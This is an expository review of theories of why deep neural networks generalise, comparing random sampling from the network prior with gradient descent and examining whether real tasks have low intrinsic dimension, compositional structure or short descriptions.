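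The student's bias toward narrow networks comes entirely from redundancy. Every weight setting is equally likely, but far more of them produce simple functions than complex ones, because most of a unit's weights have no effect once it is silent. For deeper networks, the guarantee is weaker unless each unit has a scaling factor that can switch it off, similar to those in common normalisation layers. With these factors, the number of examples needed grows with the number of weights in the teacher plus a term proportional to the student's total width.

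The condition on the target is strong. For example, a teacher with 5 hidden units depends on its input only through 5 weighted sums. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a convolutional teacher would have to be to explain the accuracy of standard networks on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, a common image network with an error of about 30%, the teacher could have at most an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and gradient descent might be unable to find it if it did.

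They also extended the result to continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, provided the training inputs stay some distance from the teacher's boundaries. On randomly generated inputs, those distances were close to the limits of numerical precision, so the extension gave no improvement over counting discrete weights. All these theorems concern guess and check, so they show that the prior alone can be enough for learning but leave open whether gradient descent uses the same prior.

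### Conflicting experiments

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023). According to this hypothesis, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the weight space than those that generalise badly. An optimiser is then likely to end up at weights that generalise well, even without a preference for them.

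They tested this with guess and check on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training examples. The network could fit the training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but guess and check rarely found such solutions. Its accuracy was close to that of SGD and much better than that of linear models.

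Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess and check only at similar values of a training loss normalised for the size of the weights, which measures by how wide a margin a network fits the data. They noted that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most networks from guess and check have a higher loss. The matching removes one of the main things that gradient descent might contribute, its tendency to find solutions with a low loss.

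Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the labels unchanged, so the scale of the weights has no effect on guess and check, but it has a large effect on SGD. Large weights give large outputs, so once the labels are right, the loss is nearly zero, the gradients vanish and training stops almost immediately.

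Peleg and Hein drew 2,000 networks with each method that fitted 16 images of zeros and sevens. The average accuracy on new images was:

| Starting weights | Guess and check | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Standard scaling | about the same | 96.3% |

They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images. Networks from well-scaled SGD had larger margins, meaning the training images lay farther from the boundary between the two labels.

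Making the networks wider improved accuracy under SGD but left it about the same under guess and check. It also did not change the probability that a random network fits the data. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and either worse or the same under SGD. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm of depth from the architecture. They limit the claim about depth to small training sets, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

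These results count against Premise 3 as a precise statement. The typical network from the prior misclassified 17% of new images and the typical SGD network fewer than 4%, so the two distributions differ substantially. But a learner with no bias would have been wrong half the time, so with only 16 examples, the prior accounts for most of the improvement over chance. SGD removes about three quarters of the remaining errors.

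Two other studies support the opposite conclusion. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used a method from statistical physics to measure the volume of weight space directly for small fully connected networks that separate points on interlocking spirals. Among networks with no training errors, those in the largest region had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth.

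Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks with training sets of about 40 to 2,500 examples. The entropy in the title is the logarithm of such a volume. The solutions with the largest volume matched or beat those that SGD found. This advantage shrank as the networks became wider and disappeared at a width of 1,000.

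### A case where theorems settle it

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. They studied matrix factorisation, where a learner must recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The learner's guess is a product of several weight matrices, which makes it a simplified deep network whose depth is the number of matrices and whose width is the size of the inner ones. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns describe it completely. Rank is the measure of complexity here.

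Their result about width applies to activations with φ(−z) = −φ(z), such as tanh or no activation at all:

*As the width grows without limit, fitting the measurements no longer changes the probability that guess and check generalises well.*

At that point, guess and check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, because the entries of the product become independent normal variables as the width grows. Measurements in some directions then carry no information about the other directions, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. For a product of two matrices without an activation, an earlier theorem proves that gradient descent with small starting weights recovers the matrix at any width, given enough suitable measurements, so its success in this case can't come from the prior.

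Their result about depth is the opposite:

*For a product of L matrices and a target of rank one, the probability that guess and check generalises badly falls as 1/L.*

A product of many random matrices is almost certainly close to rank one, so a deep network has a strong prior for the kind of target that the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the network has no activation function, that the measurements are well spread, and that the prior keeps the size of the product fixed.

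In experiments with rank-one 5 by 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout with no activation or with tanh, but somewhat less well across widths with leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. With ordinary ReLU, guess and check needed too many draws to finish.

The theorem about width does not contradict the good results that Mingard and colleagues obtained with infinitely wide networks, because the inputs differ. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular, and an infinitely wide network with a tanh activation and no thresholds gives uncorrelated outputs for perpendicular inputs. Photographs of the same object overlap, so the prior links their labels. ReLU networks give correlated outputs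 even for perpendicular inputs, which is one reason the proof does not extend to them.

The theorem still shows that a wide limit can remove all useful bias from the prior while gradient descent keeps generalising. Alexander and colleagues point out that the constants in their theorems are unspecified, so the theorems can't be used to work out how wide or deep a particular network must be for the results to apply.

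### More training data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko suggested that the experiments disagree because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues used up to about 2,500. Guess and check doesn't work for sizes in between, so Pakman and colleagues counted weight settings indirectly.

They used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, and estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with A correct training labels and Q correct test labels. The Wang–Landau algorithm does this with a random walk:

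1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine) and compute the new accuracies A' and Q'.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A', Q'), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current accuracies by a factor greater than 1.

The third step makes the walk less likely to return to combinations it has already visited, so it moves on to rare ones. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, the factor shrinks and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Among networks with no training errors, g peaks at the accuracy Q that random sampling would almost always give. The slowest run took 645 hours.

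The three convolutional networks had 75,958 weights (base), 76,282 (deeper) and 151,862 (wider). Each was tested on classifying all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST from 30, 300 or 600 examples. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, first for random sampling and then for gradient descent on the full training set.

| Dataset | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
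| MNIST | base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST | deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST | wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so random sampling beats guessing even with 30 examples. Gradient descent was more accurate in every cell, by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 points with 600. The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, it shrank in five of the six cases. With small-batch SGD, which was mostly a little less accurate, it shrank in only three, and the differences were often smaller than the variation between training runs.

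The evidence that the two methods converge is weaker than the shrinking accuracy gap suggests, because both approach 100% as data accumulate and the gap must eventually shrink. The ratio of their errors avoids this problem. On MNIST, the base network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent with 300 examples beat random sampling with 600 in all six cases.

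Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions beat SGD, which never happened in Peleg and Hein's experiments. If the amount of data were the whole explanation, SGD's advantage would have to shrink and then reverse as the training sets grew. But Yang and colleagues' smallest training sets had only about 40 examples, barely more than Peleg and Hein's largest. Forty examples may be plenty for an easy task and too few for recognising digits, so the difficulty of the task probably matters too. Pakman and colleagues warn that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks.

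Some details also differ from earlier results. Random sampling improved with width in five of the six comparisons with the base network, whereas Peleg and Hein saw no change. Depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets.

They also argue that the volume of well-generalising regions of weight space cannot be a basic property of the network, because whether a region generalises depends on the target. When the training labels are random, many weight settings fit them but none generalises. If the prior favours simple functions and the target is simple, however, the large regions do generalise. The volume hypothesis therefore follows from Premises 2 and 4 and need not be assumed separately.

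The argument of Valle Pérez and colleagues holds despite most of these disagreements, because it does not need the two distributions to be equal. If gradient descent does at least as well as a draw from the prior, the prior's good performance carries over to trained networks. Training that did much worse than the prior would be a more serious problem, but in the experiments of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues, well-tuned gradient descent always did better. Part of the performance is therefore due to the optimiser rather than the architecture, and at 30 examples that part is large.

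### Whether training forgets its starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (May 2026) found in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that training can do badly in this way. They trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale σ_w of the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5. They then measured how much the final test accuracy depended on σ_w, a dependence they call initialisation memory.

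A nine-layer ResNet trained with plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap.

| Training method | Spread in test accuracy across σ_w |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
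| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| Standard SGD recipe | 0.0 points |

Adam, AdamW and Muon are optimisers that rescale the gradient before each step. The standard recipe combines a learning rate a hundred times higher with momentum, a penalty on large weights, and random changes to the training images. It gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

A network with only two weights shows why the starting point can persist. Let the output be uvx, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. A step of size η changes u to u − ηvg and v to v − ηug. Multiplying out gives

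new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − v²).

Each step removes a fraction η²g² of the imbalance between the weights. For tiny steps this fraction is almost zero, so the initial imbalance persists however long training lasts. A penalty on large weights with strength λ also multiplies both weights by about 1 − ηλ at each step, which removes a further fraction of about 2ηλ. As the network approaches a fit, g becomes small and the first fraction nearly vanishes, but the second does not depend on g.

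Das and colleagues therefore measure training time by the accumulated effect of these terms instead of the number of passes. For SGD, they add up η² over all steps and divide by the batch size. This total was only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. With a penalty, they add up λη. The spread was still 17.4 points when that sum was about 0.9, and it fell below one point when the sum reached 4.7. They present these formulas as a way to organise the results, not as theorems about full-sized networks.

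They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation accumulated during training, not from the prior at the start. The experiment does not quite show this. Standard ResNets use ReLU units and batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights in the layer before it. Changing σ_w therefore leaves the labels that a random network gives, and so the prior P(f), essentially unchanged. In the tanh networks of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, by contrast, raising σ_w did weaken the prior. The trained ResNets no longer reflect the size of their starting weights, but they may still have the same preference for simple functions.

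On this reading, the results test Premise 3. If SGD sampled functions in proportion to the prior, accuracy should not depend on σ_w, because the prior is the same at every scale. With low-learning-rate SGD, accuracy varies with σ_w by 26.5 points, so the premise cannot hold for gradient descent in general. The standard recipe passes the test, but this does not prove that it samples from the prior, because a penalty on large weights could impose the same preference from every starting point. Separating the two explanations would require changing the prior, for instance by using a different activation, while keeping the same regularisation.

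## Whether the functions we want to learn are simple in the right way

A network's bias toward simple functions helps only if the functions we want it to learn are simple in the same way. Premise 4 is that they are. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, the evidence for this premise has to come from the data and the tasks. Researchers have proposed three structures that real tasks may have: inputs that lie near a low-dimensional surface, targets composed of functions that each take only a few inputs, and targets with a short description.

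### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

A photograph in the usual ImageNet format has 150,528 pixel values, but nearly all combinations of those values look like noise. Realistic photographs differ from their closest neighbours in a limited number of ways, such as lighting, angle and position. The intrinsic dimension D is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, and the manifold hypothesis is that D is far below the input dimension d for images and text.

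Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated D from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a D-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^D. If D is large, the tenth neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. With T_j for the distance to the jth neighbour, the estimate is

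1/D ≈ average of ln(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1,

averaged again over many images.

A low D speeds up learning in theory. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) proves that if the inputs lie on a smooth D-dimensional surface, the fully connected ReLU network that best fits the training data has a squared error of about m^(−2s/(2s+D)), up to logarithmic factors. This is Stone's rate with D in place of d, although the constant factor may still depend on d through the shape of the surface. The last column of the table applies this rate with s = 1 to Pope and colleagues' estimates for k between 3 and 20.

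| Images | Pixel values | Estimated D | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 23 to 180 times as much |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 180 to 16,000 times as much |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 16,000 to 6 million times as much |

These factors are far smaller than those for the pixel counts, but for ImageNet they are still impractically large. A smoother target would reduce them. With D = 43 and five bounded derivatives, halving the error takes about 39 times as much data. Low intrinsic dimension therefore greatly reduces the curse, provided the target is also fairly smooth along the surface.

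Networks seem to benefit from a low D. Pope and colleagues used a GAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image, to produce pictures of two dog breeds. They capped D at 16, 32, 64 or 128 by letting only some of the numbers vary. A standard image network needed more examples to tell the breeds apart when the cap was higher. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side hardly changed how many examples it needed, though this is a weak test because the enlargement only copied pixels. Real datasets with a higher D were also mostly harder to learn, with some exceptions when training sets were small.

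The estimates of D are less certain than the table suggests. Pope and colleagues checked their method on 10,000 generated images at a time. With k = 20, the estimate was about 19 for images generated by varying 16 numbers, but only about 32 for images generated by varying either 64 or 128. ImageNet's true dimension could therefore be well above 43. Other estimators give values from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that estimates also change from layer to layer inside a trained network. A ReLU layer cannot raise the dimension of its input data, so any rise from one layer to the next must come from the estimator.

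Even a reliable low estimate of D would not explain why networks beat older methods. Gaussian kernels also benefit from a low D, as their learning curves on images showed, but Favero points out that such kernels often do far worse than deep networks on the same images.

A low intrinsic dimension D does not guarantee easy learning either. A wire can visit every corner of a 20-dimensional cube once by moving along one edge at a time. The wire has D = 1, but it is about a million edges long. If the label is the parity of the corner's coordinates, the label flips from each corner to the next, and a learner that generalises only between neighbouring points on the wire needs about a million examples.

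Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, proved that functions computed by a neural network can remain hard to learn when the data lie on a surface with limited curvature. One proof covers all learners that use only averages over the data, and another covers all efficient learners but relies on a cryptographic assumption. If the surface also has a limited volume, which for the wire means a limited length, simple interpolation between examples is enough to learn these functions. Nobody has measured the volume of the surface that natural photographs lie on.

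### Targets built from small functions

The second structure concerns the target instead of the inputs. Take eight inputs and combine them in pairs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

This is a binary tree of seven two-input functions, and a tree with d inputs has d − 1 such functions. Suppose every h has a slope of at most 1 along each input, so that s = 1. Tabulating an arbitrary function of eight inputs in steps of 0.1 takes 100 million entries, but tabulating the seven small functions takes 700. With 128 inputs, the counts are 10^128 and 12,700. Errors in the lower tables add up through the tree, so a larger tree needs finer tables, but the total number of entries grows only as a power of d.

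A learner does not see the intermediate values, only the inputs and the final output. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that the saving carries over to the number of examples all the same. Write the target as a chain g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀, where each output of g_i depends on at most t_i numbers and has smoothness s_i. Deep ReLU networks can then reach, up to logarithmic factors,

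squared error ≍ the largest of m^(−2s_i*/(2s_i* + t_i)) over all i,

where s_i* is s_i multiplied by min(s_j, 1) for every later stage j. A later stage rougher than s = 1, such as a square root near zero, magnifies small errors and so lowers the effective smoothness of everything before it. The hardest stage sets the rate, and d does not appear in the exponent unless some stage takes all d inputs at once.

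In the binary tree, t = 2 and s = 1 at every stage, so the squared error falls as m^(−1/2).

| Inputs d | Functions in the tree | Data to halve the squared error, tree | Data to halve it, unstructured target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 32 | 31 | 4 times as much | 131,072 times as much |
| 128 | 127 | 4 times as much | 2^65, or about 4 × 10^19, times as much |

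No learner can improve on Schmidt-Hieber's rate for the whole class of such chains, and some older methods do not come close to it. For targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d) with s = 1, Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet estimators, which add up fixed bumps of many widths and positions. Halving the error takes a network about 2.8 times as much data at any d. It takes the wavelets at least 64 times as much at d = 10, because their bumps are fixed in advance and cannot line up with the direction in which the target varies. (The sum takes all d inputs, but it is infinitely smooth, so it does not slow the network down.)

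Schmidt-Hieber's networks differ from those people train because most of their weights must be exactly zero. For the binary tree and 50,000 examples, the theorem allows only on the order of 2,400 non-zero weights. Tang removed this condition and obtained a rate of m^(−2s/(2s+t)) for ordinary fully connected networks, where t is the largest number of inputs to any of the small functions. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) proved guarantees, including for binary trees, for networks with a cap on the total size of their weights. This cap resembles the common training penalty on large weights.

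### Whether real tasks have such parts

Images and language look compositional. Edges form textures and textures form objects, and words form phrases and sentences. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests that this is because the physical processes that generate natural data work through a sequence of scales, and each scale interacts mainly with its neighbours.

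Favero tested the idea with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Theory predicts that if data come from a tree of features, an abrupt change occurs at a particular stage of this process. Favero found such a change in images and text, but the evidence is indirect because other kinds of structure might produce a similar change.

Trained networks provide more direct evidence. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, in work described in the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*. A unit that responds to dog heads gets its strongest input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The unit for cars draws on units for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many kinds of object share the same edge detectors. The architecture doesn't require the intermediate parts to be recognisable or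 shared, so finding that they are supports the idea that the task divides up in this way. The stages alone are little evidence for it, because a layered network computes in stages whatever it learns.

Tang is more cautious about other fields. In economics, researchers can seldom justify assuming that the function they want to learn is a chain of small functions, and it is usually easier to check whether the data lie near a low-dimensional surface.

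Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, argues that no such justification is necessary, because every efficiently computable function has this form. A function is efficiently computable if a program can evaluate it in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of input bits and digits of accuracy. The proof uses the fact that a computer changes only a few bits of memory at each step, and each new value depends on a few old ones. Writing each step as a small function turns the whole run into a network with roughly as many functions as steps. *Position* (2025) combines this with earlier approximation theorems and concludes that a deep, sparse network of polynomial size can approximate any such function.

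If Poggio is right, functions that programs can compute have compositional structure. Programs already recognise cats, so the cat function must have it. But this guarantee is much weaker than the result for the binary tree, because the number of steps may be enormous and programs reuse intermediate results. In a tree, errors only add up, but a step that uses the same value twice can double that value's error, and forty such steps in a row could multiply an error by about a trillion. Tang's constant also depends on the number of small functions in an unspecified way, so the rate may apply only at extremely large m.

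Parity also has this form. The parity of two bits u and v is u + v − 2uv, whose slope along each input stays between −1 and 1. The parity of 128 bits is therefore a binary tree of 127 such functions with s = 1, and Schmidt-Hieber's rate applies to it. Since cat recognition and parity share this form, the form alone cannot explain why networks learn to recognize cats but struggle with parity.

Poggio also makes a testable prediction: if the functions inside a transformer have few inputs, researchers should be able to delete most weights in its feed-forward layers with little loss of accuracy, leaving a few per unit however wide the layers are. He cites signs that some language models tolerate the removal of up to 99% of their weights. Success would support the idea that these functions have few inputs, but failure would not refute the theorem, which guarantees that a sparse network exists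 but not that training finds it.

### Short descriptions

An experiment published in 2017 by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shows that generalization depends on the target function. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing the correct labels with random ones. According to Mingard and colleagues, the networks still reached zero training error, with only moderately more computation than the correct labels required. But no learner can predict random labels on new images better than chance.

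The photographs were the same in both cases, so their intrinsic dimension was too, and only the labels differed. Recording a random choice of one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits, and no program can shorten that record by much. But correct labels can be recorded in far fewer bits with the help of a good classifier. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy that Pope and colleagues list is 99.37%. Someone who already has that classifier could record the labels of new photographs by noting only its mistakes, which takes about 0.08 bits per label instead of 3.3.

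A learner's success shows in this way that its target has structure, but not that the target is simple in absolute terms, because the record must also include the classifier, which may have millions of weights.

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that physics makes the targets simple. To classify an image, one can ask how probable it would be under each label, so the task is to invert the process that produced the image. The logarithm of such a probability corresponds to what physicists call an energy function. In the laws of physics, energy functions are typically polynomials of low degree, involve mostly neighbouring elements and are the same everywhere in space. These properties greatly reduce the number of coefficients, as a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels shows:

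| Assumption about the function | Numbers needed to specify it |
|---|---|
| None | 2^784, or about 10^236 |
| Products of at most two pixels | 307,721 |
| Products of neighbouring pixels only | 2,297 |
| The same coefficients everywhere | 4 |

The argument makes it plausible that the world produces data by simple rules, but this doesn't establish that recognition is simple. People decide what counts as a cat or a sarcastic review, and no energy function defines these categories. Inferring causes from the output of a simple process can also be hard. A short program can run the process on every possible cause and pick the most probable one, but it may take longer than the age of the universe.

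*Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that training is a tractable search for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. The clearest example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the training pairs and did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly perfect. Around the same time, its weights developed a method that places each number on a circle and adds angles. Both memorisation and the circle method fitted the training data, so something other than fit favoured the circle method, which has a shorter description.

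The essay presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that a few well-understood cases do not prove a consistent preference for simple algorithms. Modular addition also has a very short exact rule, and no such rule is known for recognising dogs.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version of such a learner in the 1960s. It predicts a sequence of bits by running all programs at once and giving each program of length K a weight of 2^(−K). If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the learner gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), however long it becomes. Each time the learner gives the next correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence so far at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times. This limit does not depend on the number of inputs the program handles, so the learner avoids the curse of dimensionality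 for targets with short descriptions.

No computer can run this learner, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why no computable substitute can match it. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a line that picks the opposite bit, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor. The predictor never does better than chance on it. Likewise, a neural network with its training procedure does no better than chance on some sequences whose descriptions are hardly longer than the training code. Every practical learner therefore favours some simple targets over others.

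Mingard, Rees and colleagues pointed out a similarity between Solomonoff induction and networks: both keep every hypothesis and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. Sterkenburg replies that the similarity explains little. Any assignment of probabilities corresponds to a code that gives probable things short descriptions, so every learner favours what is simple in its own code. Kolmogorov complexity does not settle which code is right, because the length of the shortest description depends on the programming language. For any two languages the difference is bounded by a constant, but for any particular sequence one can choose languages that make the difference as large as one likes. Sterkenburg concludes that no prior is justified in itself, and that after finding out what a network favours, we still have to ask which kinds of data suit it.

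This is a sound objection to any claim that networks work because simplicity is a guide to truth. It does not refute Premise 4 as a claim about particular data. Mingard and colleagues stated the premise conditionally, saying that the bias would help explain generalisation if it matches the structure of the data. We can test the match without choosing a measure of complexity by calculating the probability P(S) that the network's prior gives to the correct labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this test on image datasets. By this test, digits are simple in the right way, while photographs barely are for the very wide networks that the calculation describes.

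### How the three structures come apart

A target built from a few small functions also has a fairly short description. For a target with d input bits, specifying G gates that each take two bits requires at most about G(4 + 2 log₂(d + G)) bits, which is about 1,900 bits for the parity of 100 bits. A short program, however, can be broken into a manageable number of small functions only if it also runs fast. Intrinsic dimension is independent of both the number of parts and the description length, because it describes the inputs rather than the target.

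| Task | Low-dimensional inputs | Few small parts | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on photographs | yes | no | no |
| Parity of 100 random bits | no | yes, 99 | yes |
| A random circuit of a million gates, on random bits | no | a million | no, tens of millions of bits |
| Perfect play in chess on an n by n board | no | none known | yes |

Chess is in the table because its rules fit on a page and a short program could search every line of play. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play must grow exponentially with the size of the board. The random circuit is the opposite case, because a computer evaluates it in an instant but a learner would need tens of millions of examples to identify it.

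### What gradient descent can find

The guarantees so far are for a learner that finds the best-fitting network in its class. Schmidt-Hieber measures how far training falls short of this with Δ, the gap between the fitted network's average training error and the lowest training error that any network in the class could reach. If Δ is small, the rate for compositional targets holds. If Δ is larger than that rate, the error on new inputs is Δ, up to a constant factor. Tang assumes that training finds the best fit. Neither theorem covers the usual practice of training a huge network until it also fits the noise in the labels, because the networks in both are too small to do so.

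Efficient training also cannot always find the best fit. Suppose the label is one bit of a message encrypted with a secret 256-bit key. The target has a short description, consisting of the cipher's program and the key, and a computer can evaluate it quickly in small steps. A few hundred examples almost certainly leave only one possible key. But a learner that could predict the label in a reasonable time would break the cipher, so if secure ciphers exist, no efficient training method can learn this target from any practical number of examples.

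Poggio suggests that gradient descent is tractable for compositional networks because they have few weights. This does not hold in general, since a few hundred weights can compute the parity of 100 bits, yet gradient descent struggles to learn it. Poggio's better-founded suggestion is that a learner can pick up each small function separately if the data include the intermediate steps. Parity becomes easy when every example lists the running parity after each bit, because each running parity depends only on the previous one and the current bit. Poggio argues that text provides similar intermediate steps for language models, which learn to predict every next word instead of a single final answer.

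*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that gradient descent on residual networks learns very deep hierarchies of functions if the labels are detailed enough to reflect the levels of the hierarchy. With ordinary labels, other efficient algorithms can learn these hierarchies, but nobody has proved that gradient descent on networks can.

Depth can also help when there are no intermediate labels. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) describes a class of layered targets that deep networks learn by gradient descent from far fewer examples than any shallow model needs. Yatin Dandi and colleagues introduced this class in 2025.

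*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) makes the same distinction between what the statistical bounds guarantee and what gradient descent can learn from a finite training set. It uses the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data by expanding a class label into a few features, each feature into smaller ones, and so on for L levels. If each feature has r possible expansions, supervised learning needs on the order of r^L examples. When every expansion produces a pair, the input has d = 2^L parts, so r^L equals d² for r = 4. For d = 128, that is about 16,000 examples, up to a constant.

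The random hierarchy has the same tree shape as parity, but its lowest-level features correlate with the label. A network can learn something useful from one small group of inputs before it has learned the rest, as it can with staircase functions but not with parity. Photographs seem closer to the random hierarchy. A patch of fur makes "dog" more likely than "truck", so a network can learn from fur before it learns what a head looks like.
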